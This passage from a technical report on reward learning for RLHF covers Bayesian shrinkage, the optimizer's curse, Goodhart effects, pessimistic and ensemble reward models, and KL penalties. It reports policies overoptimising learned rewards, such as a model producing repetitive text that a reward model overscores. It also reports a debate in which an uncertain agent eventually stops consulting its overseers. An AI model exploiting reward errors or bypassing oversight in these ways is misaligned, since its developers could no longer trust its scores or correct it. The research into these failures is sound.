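A method that fits only the labels will overrate a rare output that wins its few comparisons by luck. A Bayesian would also consider how common good outputs of this kind are. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 rare kinds of output, and each appears in two comparisons with an ordinary answer. Only 100 are obviously better than the ordinary answer, and the other 9,900 are obviously worse. With a flip rate of 10%, about 81 of the good kinds and 99 of the bad ones win both comparisons. A kind that wins twice therefore has only a 45% chance of being good, but a fit to the labels alone gives all 180 of these kinds the same very high score.

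The Bayesian alternative is to give the optimiser the posterior mean, which is an output's expected true reward given the data and a prior. The prior is a probability distribution describing what the developer believed about true rewards before seeing any labels. This adjustment is called shrinkage because the posterior mean usually lies between the noisy score and the prior mean.

### Why the posterior mean is the best reward to optimise

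Suppose a developer has data D and must choose a policy q. The true reward r*(y) of each output is uncertain, so the developer can only maximise its expected value:

E[sum of q(y) · r*(y), given D] = sum of q(y) · m(y), where m(y) = E[r*(y), given D]

The developer chooses q using D alone, so q is fixed once D is known and can move outside the expectation. The result then depends only on the means of the uncertain rewards, m(y), and not on their variances or correlations.

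The same argument works for KL-regularised optimisation, because the divergence penalty does not involve the true reward r*. Taking the expected value of the objective therefore only replaces r* with the posterior mean m, and the best policy is proportional to p(y) · exp(m(y)/β). For best-of-n, the draft with the highest posterior mean has the highest expected true reward.

Using the posterior mean is consistent with the theorem that an exact optimiser does best with the true reward, r*. A developer who knew r* would do better by using it, but the posterior mean is the best reward that anyone can compute from the data.

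The derivation assumes risk neutrality, meaning that value is linear in the reward. Suppose one output certainly has a reward of 4, while another has a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Their posterior means are 4 and 5, so the optimiser selects the second. But if the developer's satisfaction grows as the square root of the reward, the first output gives 2 and the second only 1.58 on average. Applying the square root before averaging solves this, because the reward then measures what the developer values. Some developers also score uncertain outputs below their posterior mean.

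The choice must also be final. If the developer will later collect labels on whatever the policy produces, trying an uncertain output has extra value because it reveals information, and the posterior mean does not include that value. The hardest conditions to meet are that the prior and the noise model are correct.

### How far to shrink a score

In the Gaussian case, true rewards have prior mean μ and prior variance t. The recorded score x is the true reward plus an independent error with mean zero and variance s. Bayes' rule weights the prior mean by 1/t and the score by 1/s, which gives

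posterior mean = μ + t/(t + s) · (x − μ)

The fraction t/(t + s) is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between outputs. If the noise variance equals the prior variance, every score moves halfway to the prior mean.

When all outputs have the same noise variance and the same prior, shrinkage only rescales the scores, so best-of-n makes the same choice. A KL-regularised optimiser becomes more cautious, as if the developer had multiplied β by (t + s)/t. In the earlier example, halving the rewards was a mistake because 0, 1 and 3 were the true rewards. If they are instead noisy scores and half of their variance is noise, the more cautious policy is better. A developer could also find that policy by tuning β, without a Bayesian calculation.

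Shrinkage can change the ranking even when all scores are equally noisy, if the prior means differ. Suppose two answers score 6 and 5, but the first comes from a model whose answers average 0 and the second from a model whose answers average 4. Shrinking each score halfway towards its model's average gives 3 and 4.5, so the second answer now ranks higher.

The posterior mean shrinks noisy scores and also corrects for flipped labels, even though that correction widens the fitted gaps. Suppose a developer knows that one of two outputs is better by 2 but not which one. With a flip rate of 10%, a single label in favour of output A gives a posterior mean gap of 1.22, compared with 1.52 if no labels flip. At the same flip rate, three labels in favour of A raise the estimate to 1.94. Allowing for flips shrinks the estimate further when there are few labels, but as labels accumulate it restores the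 gap that an uncorrected fit compresses.

### Unequal noise can reverse the ranking

Suppose a single rating has a noise variance of 12, so the average of three independent ratings has a noise variance of 4. Output A has one rating of 10, and output B has three ratings that average 6. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 4, A's posterior mean is 4/16 · 10 = 2.5 and B's is 4/8 · 6 = 3.

Best-of-n would choose A from the raw scores and B from the posterior means. With β = 1 and a reference model that produces A and B equally often, a KL-regularised optimiser would produce A 98% of the time under the raw scores, while the best policy produces it 38% of the time. The expected loss on the regularised objective from using the raw scores is 0.87.

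The reversal depends on the prior. If the prior variance were above 8, A would rank first, because a score of 10 would be less surprising. A would also rank first if the prior variance stayed at 4 and the prior mean were above 2. A developer who misjudges how much outputs vary in quality could therefore reverse a correct ranking.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts studied the same problem before reward models became common. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, so its error averages zero. But the estimate for the chosen alternative is too high on average, because an alternative is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. Smith and Winkler cite related work on competitive bidding from 1971.

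*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose the chosen alternative has estimate V and true value v, and the truly best alternative has estimate V′ and true value v′. V is at least V′ because the chosen alternative has the highest estimate, and v is at most v′ because the best alternative has the highest true value. Therefore V − v is at least V′ − v′. Which alternative is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so V′ − v′ averages zero, and the average of V − v cannot be negative.

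The effect grows with the number of alternatives. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's example in which every alternative is worth 0 and the errors are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three alternatives and 1.54 with ten. Under the same assumptions, the winner of best-of-500 would score about three standard deviations above its true reward.

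The overestimate is smaller when the alternatives differ in value, though the reduction is less than the original paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation model. For three alternatives worth −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported, even though the decision maker chooses the best one 73% of the time. Errors that the alternatives share do less harm. For example, if a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the error doesn't change which answer scores highest.

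A choice can be right even if its result is disappointing. In these examples the errors are equally large for every alternative, so the one with the highest estimate is still the best guess, though the decision maker expects too much from it. This overestimate does no harm under best-of-n, but it leads a KL-regularised optimiser to move too far from the reference model for an advantage that is partly luck.

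Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank alternatives by their posterior means. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that introduced many people in AI alignment to the problem, presents this as a straightforward solution. It works because errors in posterior means average zero given the scores, which the developer knows when choosing. They therefore also average zero for whichever output the developer selects using those scores. Errors in raw scores instead average zero over repeated ratings of an output with a fixed true reward, which the developer doesn't know.

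AI alignment researchers usually call this effect regressional Goodhart. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model a proxy as the true goal plus Gaussian noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise. They describe this as the most fundamental of four Goodhart effects and argue that it is unavoidable.

Shrinking noisy scores to their posterior means corrects a developer's expectation of the reward, but it doesn't recover the reward lost because the scores are noisy. Suppose ten outputs have true rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the errors in their scores also have variance 1. The highest score averages 2.18, but the true reward of that output averages only 1.09. The posterior mean is half the score, so it predicts the right average. A developer who knew the true rewards could get an average of 1.54, and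 no adjustment to the scores recovers the missing 0.45.

### When an extreme score is evidence of error

When all scores have Gaussian noise with the same variance, a higher score always means a higher posterior mean. This relationship can fail when errors have heavier tails. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution and errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, which is also symmetric around zero but produces huge values far more often. The table compares the posterior means in this case with those for Gaussian errors of variance 1.

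| Score | Posterior mean, Gaussian errors | Posterior mean, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With Cauchy errors, the posterior mean peaks at a score of around 2.5, then falls back towards zero. A score of 10 must come from an extreme true reward, an extreme error or a mixture of the two. A true reward of 10 has a density e^50 times lower than a true reward of 0, while an error of 10 has a density only 101 times lower than an error of 0. The high score is therefore almost certainly due to error. The developer learns very little about the output from it, and would do better to choose an output that scores 1.

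With a standard normal prior, the posterior mean at any score equals the rate at which the logarithm of the density of observed scores is falling there. If the errors are Gaussian, this rate increases linearly with the score, so the best learned reward is a rescaling of the score. If the errors have exponential tails, the rate levels off, and if they are Cauchy, it declines roughly as 2 divided by the score. In both of these cases, the best learned reward is a nonlinear function of the score.

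Replacing raw scores with posterior means greatly changes the result of optimisation. At β = 1, KL-regularised optimisation of the raw score multiplies the odds of an output that scores 10 against one that scores 0 by about 22,000. With the Cauchy posterior means, that factor is about 1.2, and it is at most about 2.1 for any score. Best-of-n on the raw scores eventually gets worse as n grows, because the highest score is increasingly likely to come from a huge error. In the limit, the selected draft is no better on average than a random one. The catastrophic Goodhart theorem, which is also used to argue for changing the optimiser, extends this kind of failure to policies with a KL penalty.

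If we swap the two distributions, so that true rewards are Cauchy and errors are normal, the posterior mean for a score of 10 is 9.80. The developer should then shrink the score very little. How much to shrink an extreme score therefore depends on whether true rewards or errors have the heavier tail, and this is hard to learn from data because extreme cases are rare.

Heavy tails can arise even when each error is Gaussian. Suppose the standard deviation of the error varies between items according to an exponential distribution, and the developer cannot see which items are noisy. A very high score then suggests that the item is noisy, and the posterior mean again rises and later falls as the score increases. If the developer could see each item's noise variance, the Gaussian formula would apply to each item separately.

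### What more labels change

Averaging k independent ratings of an output divides the noise variance by k, so the weight on the average score becomes t/(t + s/k). With t = 4 and s = 12, the weight is 0.25 for one rating, 0.8 for twelve and 0.99 for 300. As k grows, the posterior mean approaches the true reward, so the shrinkage view differs from the view that the learned reward should match r* only in how to handle limited data.

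This convergence requires labels that identify the reward. Suppose annotators share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, that adds the same error to every rating of a given output. Averaging more ratings doesn't remove this error. If its variance across outputs is 4, the weight approaches 4/(4 + 4), or one half, as the number of ratings grows.

With comparison labels, the temperature also has to come from the prior, because the labels depend only on the ratio of the reward gap to the temperature. The posterior mean of the gap is the estimated ratio multiplied by the expected temperature.

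Because rare outputs have few labels, shrinkage stays strongest on them, and they are often the ones that a powerful optimiser finds.

### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where a decision maker is supposed to get the probability distributions. One answer is to estimate the prior from the scores of many similar items. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate of its contents. The first estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each contains an error equal to the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. All nine of these boxes contain 45 coins, including the one marked 60, which looks best.

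The nine uncertain estimates have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5. That leaves about 5 for real differences between boxes, so the weight on each estimate is 5/71.5, or 0.07. Shrinking the nine estimates towards their average of 48.6 lowers the estimate of 60 to 49.4, so the box with exactly 50 coins is the better choice. The margin is small and nine boxes are not many, but the calculation requires only knowledge of the dice, not prior beliefs about the contents.

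Statisticians call models that learn a shared prior in this way hierarchical. Smith and Winkler used one, and the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions a paper published the year after theirs that applied hierarchical Bayesian analysis to much the same problem. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their method reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when the data substantially violated its assumptions. This is encouraging for choices among measured items, but the estimated prior may not apply when an optimiser generates outputs unlike any in the data.

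Shrinking scores towards a poorly chosen prior can give worse results than leaving them unadjusted. The guarantee against disappointment doesn't rule this out, because it is an average over true rewards drawn from the developer's own prior, so it holds mathematically for any prior, however unrealistic.

Suppose a developer knows that 80% of annotators approve of one answer. Fifty new answers each have a true approval rate of 50%, but the developer's prior for each rate is uniform from 0 to 100%. Four annotators rate each new answer. If all four approve of an answer, its posterior mean is 5/6, or 83%, which is higher than the known 80%. There is a 96% chance that at least one of the fifty gets four approvals by luck, and the developer then chooses it over the better answer. Testing more answers makes this mistake more likely. A hierarchical model could avoid it by estimating how much the true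 rates differ from the approval counts, which vary no more than chance would predict.

### Whether Bayesian reasoning defeats Goodhart's law

In the alignment literature, this disagreement over priors became a debate about whether Bayesian reasoning can fully overcome Goodhart's law. Optimists argue that an agent with correct beliefs about the errors in its proxy should maximise the expected true reward given the proxy. Some choices may still turn out badly, but their results will not be predictably worse than expected, and no other rule does better with the same information.

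Even people who accept this argument recognise that nobody can compute the ideal beliefs, so a real agent maximises an expectation based on approximate ones. That expectation is itself a proxy, and optimising it favours outputs for which the approximate beliefs are too optimistic. Adding a prior over the errors in those beliefs leaves the same problem, because that prior is also approximate.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayes defeats regressional Goodhart. He starts from the intuition that if a slightly wrong reward function is dangerous to optimise, an average of several such functions should also be dangerous, because the average is slightly wrong too. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees that as a difference of degree.

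His more precise objection concerns calibration. An estimator is calibrated if raising or lowering its estimates according to their size cannot make them more accurate. A posterior mean is calibrated if the prior is correct, but otherwise it can remain too high even after many observations. Demski gives the example of a system whose estimates above 0.99 are usually far too high, with a true average of 0.5. A calibrated learner would lower these estimates, so outputs with estimates of about 0.989 would then rank highest. This adjusts the reward using its past accuracy instead of a prior. Demski acknowledges that it cannot help with extreme values that the learner has rarely encountered.

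Bayesian guarantees also usually require realisability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those the prior covers. A reply to the post accepts this requirement and proposes to meet it by defining the desired reward through an explicit procedure and considering a very large set of candidates. Demski doubts that humans have an exact utility function that such a set could contain.

Even a prior that includes r* may give it little influence. Suppose r* has a probability of 40%, and several wrong candidates that agree with each other share the other 60%. An ordinary output is worth 1 under every candidate, and a strange one is worth 10 under the wrong candidates and −10 under r*. The strange output has a posterior mean of 2, so the optimiser chooses it. Demski's rough analysis suggests that r* needs a weight above one half to guarantee it any influence, though he adds that plausible candidates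 will usually overlap more than in this worst case. According to the reply, the threshold also depends on how value responds to resources. If r* falls steeply when some essential feature is missing, the optimiser has more reason to preserve that feature.

Another commenter argues that an uncertain agent would ask its overseers before acting on a plan that even one plausible candidate scores very low. Demski answers that asking has drawbacks and eventually stops being worthwhile. The agent then optimises the remaining mixture of candidates, and the highest average score may come from unusual outputs that the candidates score differently.

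The posterior-mean theorem still holds, because the strange output is the better bet if the probabilities are correct. The dispute is about whether a developer can specify probabilities that stay accurate for the outputs the optimiser finds. A developer can partly test this for weak optimisers. Best-of-16, for example, picks one of 16 ordinary drafts, so the developer can collect careful ratings of many winners and compare them with the predicted rewards. If a policy produces outputs the reference model almost never would, the developer would need labels on those outputs to run the test, and the prior matters most before those labels exist.

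### When the proxy is already the right target

In some situations the posterior mean is the proxy itself, so no adjustment is needed. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that knows a proxy and believes that the true reward equals the proxy plus an unknown error. If every error is as likely as its negative, the errors cancel in expectation, and the agent does best by maximising the proxy.

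Errors are symmetric around zero in both Armstrong's model and the Gaussian model, but only the Gaussian model implies that scores should be shrunk towards the prior. In the Gaussian model, the score equals the true reward plus an error that is independent of the true reward, so high scores tend to contain positive errors. In Armstrong's model, the true reward equals the proxy plus an error that is symmetric whatever the value of the proxy, so high proxy values are no more likely to be overestimates than low ones.

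Both cases arise in practice. A single human rating resembles the Gaussian model and should be shrunk. A reward model trained to minimise squared error on plenty of ratings may be closer to Armstrong's, because it predicts the average rating of outputs with given features. Its predictions for outputs like those in its training data are already approximately posterior means, so shrinking them again would correct for the noise twice.

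Optimising an average of candidate rewards can also look like overoptimisation when it is the best available choice. Suppose a robot earns 1 per turn on one of two squares, one to its left and one to its right, and can never find out which. If it gives the left square a probability of 50.1%, its best policy is to go left and stay there, because alternating would waste turns moving between the squares. Someone who cared only about the right square, but did not yet know which square the robot would think more likely, would also prefer the robot to commit to one.

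This reassurance holds only if the true reward is among the candidates and the prior does not penalise it for being complicated. The candidates also need comparable scales, because one that ranges up to 1,000 outweighs one that ranges up to 1 even if its probability is only 1%. Each must include any diminishing returns before averaging. If the value of time on the correct square grows as the square root of the number of turns, spending 100 turns on the left square has an expected value of 5.01, while spending 50 on each square has an expected value of 7.07, ignoring travel.

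Armstrong argues in *The reverse Goodhart problem* that expecting overoptimisation implies some knowledge of the true reward. For example, if someone cares about total welfare but uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy, true value can grow faster than the proxy during optimisation. A developer who expects very high scores to overstate the true reward therefore has information that a symmetric prior leaves out, and the posterior mean is the right target only if the prior includes that information.

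## The view that uncertain outputs should be scored below their expected value

A developer who distrusts the prior can score uncertain outputs below their posterior mean, an approach known as pessimism. In the earlier example, a new answer with a true approval rate of 50% received four approvals by luck. A uniform prior gave it a posterior mean of 83%, so it ranked above an answer known to have an approval rate of 80%. Subtracting one posterior standard deviation, which is 14 percentage points, would have lowered the new answer's score to 69% and ranked it below the known answer.

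If the uniform prior was correct, this caution lowers approval by 3 points on average. If the prior was wrong in the way described, it prevents a loss of 30 points. Pessimism is the better choice when the developer thinks the second case has a probability above 10%. A Bayesian who added that case to the prior could make the same choice, so pessimism here is an easy substitute for a better prior.

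Mistakes about the prior tend to do more harm when they cause overestimates than when they cause underestimates. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that optimisers select overestimated outputs. An underestimated output usually goes unused, and the only loss is its advantage over the next best one.

The errors are also likely to be largest where the reward model has seen little data. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer from a language model trained for too long against a learned reward. The answer keeps repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The learned reward model scored it 7.1, while the gold reward model scored it −0.9.

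### A policy ruined by one comparison

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that optimising the reward that best fits the labels can fail where a pessimistic method succeeds. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The policy picks the highest-scoring answer, without a KL penalty.

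Their example has four answers and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

Annotators compare answers 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and compare answers 2 and 3 once. Answer 2 has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the maximum-likelihood fit gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy picks answer 1 or 2 instead of answer 4, losing at least 1. Increasing n doesn't help, because only one comparison gives any information about the first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

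Their alternative, pessimistic maximum likelihood, considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the labels. It scores each policy by its worst value over that set and picks the policy with the best worst value. For a policy whose outputs have average features φ, the score is

(φ − v) · w − f · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ − v)‖

Here w is the vector of fitted weights and v is a reference point. The matrix Σ averages the squared feature differences between compared outputs, so it is large in directions that annotators compared often. The factor f sets the width of the confidence region and shrinks roughly as the square root of d/n, where d is the number of features.

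When v is zero, the penalty on answer 4 shrinks as n grows, because annotators compared answers 1 and 2 many times and those answers differ only in the second feature. The penalty on answers 1 and 2 never shrinks, so the pessimistic policy avoids them, and its loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of n.

In general, the loss is at most a constant times f · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖, where φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy. This coverage condition requires the labels to be informative only about the best policy relative to the reference point v, so they can be sparse for everything else. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

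The reference point matters because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. In their example that would be answer 2, and the result would reverse. Answers 3 and 4 would become uncertain, since a single comparison connects them to answer 2, and the pessimistic policy would pick answer 1 or 2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because answer 4 is poorly covered relative to answer 2.

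Pessimism's advantage here is also in the worst case. Suppose the first feature's weight is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and n is large. The maximum-likelihood policy makes the wrong choice 27% of the time in either case and loses about 0.27 on average. The pessimistic policy with v at zero loses almost nothing when the weight is −1 but loses 1 when the weight is 1, for an average of 0.5.

### One formula for an uncertain reward

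Hahami and colleagues derive a pessimistic reward for KL-regularised optimisation, along with an optimistic counterpart. They start with a distribution b(r) that describes the developer's beliefs about the reward r of one output. The developer must give the optimiser a single number instead of this distribution.

For the pessimistic reward, imagine an adversary who can replace b with any other distribution Q but pays β · KL(Q, b) for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

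minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q, b)]

This is the KL-regularised problem from the start of the report with the sign of the reward reversed, so the same algebra solves it. The adversary's best choice is the distribution proportional to b(r) · exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this distribution back gives −β · log E[exp(−r/β)], where the expectation is over b.

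For the optimistic reward, Hahami and colleagues use control as inference, which treats choosing an output as inferring which output was successful. They shift the rewards so that the maximum is 0 and assume that an output with reward r succeeds with probability exp(r/β). When r is uncertain, the probability of success is E[exp(r/β)]. Bayes' rule, with the reference model p(y) as the prior over outputs, then gives a policy proportional to p(y) · E[exp(r/β)]. An exact KL-regularised optimiser would produce the same policy if its reward were β · log E[exp(r/β)].

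The two results differ only in their signs:

effective reward = ± β · log E[exp(± r/β)]

If b is Gaussian, this simplifies to the mean plus or minus the variance divided by 2β. Other distributions add further terms. The first of these depends on skewness and has the same sign whether the variance term is added or subtracted, so a long upper tail raises even the pessimistic reward.

Suppose β is 0.5. Output A has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, while output B has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.1. The last column assumes that the reference model produces A and B equally often.

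| Reward given to the optimiser | Output A | Output B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.94 |
| Posterior mean | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| Pessimistic | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.31 |

Pessimism reverses the ranking because A is much more uncertain than B. If both had the same variance, the penalty would lower both scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Pessimism about Gaussian rewards therefore differs from using the posterior mean only when some outputs for a prompt are more uncertain than others.

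### Averages, minimums and variance penalties

Developers often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the members' scores. The first takes their mean, and the second, worst-case optimisation, takes their minimum. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, takes the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ is a number the developer chooses.

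Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the pessimistic formula if each member's score is equally likely to be the true reward. As β grows, the adversary's changes are penalized more heavily, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty on changes vanishes, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. For Gaussian beliefs, the formula is exactly the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other beliefs, the variance penalty is an approximation that drops the higher-order terms.

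Suppose eight members of an ensemble give an answer a score of 5 and two give it 0. The mean is 4, the variance is also 4, and the minimum is 0.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −4.00 |

The approximation is good when β is large, but at β = 0.25 it gives a score far below the lowest score from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a score that low.

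They nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default, because ensembles typically have only three to ten members and the higher terms are hard to estimate. The variance is hard to estimate too. With five members, the estimate's typical error is about 71% of the true variance. In small samples, the exact formula gives too high a reward on average, so it is less pessimistic than intended.

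### Three objectives behind three rewards

The same beliefs lead to three different rewards because each reward solves a different optimisation problem. The posterior mean maximises the expected value of the regularised objective, as the previous section showed. The pessimistic reward maximises the objective against an adversary who can distort the developer's beliefs but incurs a penalty for doing so. The optimistic reward can be written as the solution to the same problem with the adversary replaced by an ally, who shifts probability towards high rewards and incurs the same penalty.

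Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic reward the "Bayesian-optimal" way to use an uncertain reward model, if we accept their assumption about success and ignore robustness. Bayes' rule does give that policy once we condition on success, but doing so also changes our beliefs about the reward, because success is more likely if the reward is high. A developer who has not yet seen the result has no reason to make that update.

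The optimistic reward can favor a gamble that a risk-neutral Bayesian would reject. Suppose one output is certain to be worth 5, while another has a 1% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0. At β = 1, the gamble's optimistic reward is log(0.99 + 0.01 · exp(10)), or about 5.40, which is higher than 5 even though its expected reward is only 0.1.

In the example with outputs A and B, the risk-neutral policy produces A 73% of the time. On the expected regularised objective, the optimistic policy scores 0.08 lower than the risk-neutral policy, and the pessimistic policy scores 0.19 lower. If the beliefs are correct and the developer is risk-neutral, both adjustments make the policy worse. Pessimism needs another justification, such as doubts about the beliefs or a particular aversion to bad outcomes.

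Even a developer who is averse to uncertainty may not want this version of pessimism. The adversary distorts beliefs about each output separately, although errors can cancel across outputs. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 outputs whose rewards have independent errors with variance 1, its average reward has a variance of only 0.01. The formula still subtracts 1/(2β) from every output's expected reward. Pessimistic maximum likelihood avoids this by using the single reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole.

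The formula also uses β to limit both how far the policy may move from the reference model and how far the adversary may move beliefs from b. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two limits are distinct and that they set them equal for simplicity. They suggest a developer could use cβ for the adversary instead, with c chosen to reflect the desired pessimism. They also present λ = 1/(2β) as a principled default that removes the need for tuning, but the derivation doesn't support that because it doesn't require c to be 1.

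In the earlier example, the pessimistic reward ranks B above A when the adversary's coefficient c is below 0.9 and A above B when c is higher. A developer who keeps β at 0.5 for the policy but sets c to 2 would therefore prefer A.

If c is set to 1, halving β to optimise harder doubles the influence of the mean on the policy's log-odds but quadruples the influence of the variance. A developer can then be risk-neutral only by letting β go to infinity, where the policy is just the reference model. With separate coefficients, a developer can use the posterior mean at any β.

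One reason to tie λ to β is that harder optimisation finds more errors, so it may call for more caution. The tie also adjusts the penalty to the reward's units. If every score doubles, the variance quadruples, so λ has to halve to keep the penalty in proportion. This happens automatically when the developer doubles β to match.

In PPO training, however, Coste and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and β to 0.01, while the rule gives a λ of 50 for that β. They found that a λ of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n, but the rule doesn't apply there because best-of-n has no β. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for poorly calibrated uncertainty. If so, the developer still has to tune λ.

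### Whether the KL penalty is already enough

The four-answer example has no KL penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that when there is a KL penalty, a developer can use the maximum-likelihood reward without adjustment. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best regularised objective grows as 1/ε, the same rate that earlier work proved for a pessimistic method.

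The proof relies on a bound on how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, an exact optimiser raises or lowers an output's probability under the reference model by a factor of at most exp(1/β), so it cannot concentrate on an output that the reference model almost never produces. Labels that cover the reference model's outputs therefore also cover those of any policy the optimiser could choose.

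This protection weakens quickly as β falls. The theorem requires a number of comparisons proportional to exp(2/β)/β, which is about 15 times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 1, and about 660 million times as large at β = 0.1. The earlier example of a harmful output with a mistaken score of 14 at β = 1 corresponds to β = 1/14 on this scale, where the theorem offers no practical protection. Wu and colleagues' main simulations use only six possible actions and β = 1, and compare the unadjusted reward with optimistic methods instead of pessimistic ones.

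The theorem also requires labels that cover everything the reference model produces. Zhu and colleagues' example fails this condition if the reference model produces all four answers, because annotators never see answer 4. Developers can usually get better coverage by sampling both responses in each pair from the reference model, as Coste and colleagues did. Pessimism is still useful when the labeled responses come from elsewhere, or when β is small.

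Xu and colleagues make the opposite claim, that a sufficiently pessimistic reward makes the KL penalty unnecessary. They argue that distance from the reference model is a poor measure of uncertainty, so the penalty is too weak for some policies and too strong for others. Their method fine-tunes a reward model to minimise

(average reward of its own best-of-n policy) − (average reward of a reference policy) + w · (prediction error on the labels)

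The difference between the averages is large when optimising the reward model seems to bring a large gain. Minimising this difference removes gains that the labels do not support, while the last term keeps the reward model consistent with the labels. A larger w means less pessimism. The method needs no separate estimate of uncertainty, but the developer has to choose w. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee only for comparisons with best-of-n policies that the data cover. Without a KL penalty, a later optimiser could still find errors that best-of-n did not expose during fine-tuning.

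### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

A variance penalty helps only if the variance is large where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Hahami and colleagues warn that ordinary Bradley-Terry training makes this harder to achieve, because it treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. They recommend recording annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, a squared error on predicted probabilities that rewards accurate confidence.

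Yang and colleagues instead estimate the uncertainty from the training loss. They train a reward model as usual, then approximate the posterior over its fine-tuned weights with a Gaussian that is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit to the labels. This gives a variance for each output, which tends to be larger for outputs unlike the training data. They then subtract a multiple of the variance or the standard deviation from the output's estimated reward.

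Neither approach detects errors in the labels, such as annotators' shared bias towards confident answers. More labels reduce the variance but not the bias, so the penalty is smallest on the kinds of answers that annotators have mislabelled most often.

Ensembles have the same weakness. Coste and colleagues trained every member on identical data, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In the earlier example, a rare, bad kind of output won both of its comparisons because annotators' labels were flipped. Every member learns from the same two wrong labels, so all of them may score that kind of output highly. Their scores then vary little, and even the lowest is too high. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy overoptimised all the members of an ensemble at once.

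Members of an ensemble can also disagree about the overall level of their scores, which doesn't affect how well they fit the comparisons. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, while another scores them 5 and 7. The minimum scores are 1 and 0, so the first answer ranks higher. Adding 10 to all of the first model's scores changes the minimums to 5 and 7, so the second answer ranks higher. Developers can avoid this by subtracting each model's score for a common reference before they combine the scores. Zhu and colleagues include a reference point in their method for a similar reason, and Xu and colleagues score each policy relative to a reference policy.

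A pessimistic developer can reject good outputs because they are unfamiliar, even when the uncertainty estimates are accurate. Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism excludes high-quality policies during training. Like output A, a strong answer in an unusual style may have a high posterior mean and a high variance. A fixed penalty will keep the policy away from that answer no matter how often it would have succeeded.

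Labeling more of these answers would resolve the uncertainty, but a pessimistic policy rarely produces them. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest collecting data optimistically, by asking annotators to compare the pairs whose feature differences are least covered by past comparisons. A developer can do this and still be pessimistic when choosing what to deploy.

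## The view that the best reward depends on the optimiser

Shrinkage and pessimism both respond to uncertainty about the true reward, r*, so a developer who knew r* exactly would need neither. Some researchers argue that even this developer might do better by training on a different reward. The proof that no training reward does better than r* assumes an exact optimiser, but real training stops after a limited number of steps and estimates each step from limited samples. A policy trained on another reward may therefore score higher on r* by the time training stops.

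This argument would hold even if every label were correct, but label noise adds to the problem. Flipped comparisons compress the gaps between rewards, which slows training. Noise also leaves errors in the learned reward, and their effects depend on which outputs the optimiser visits.

### The optimal reward problem

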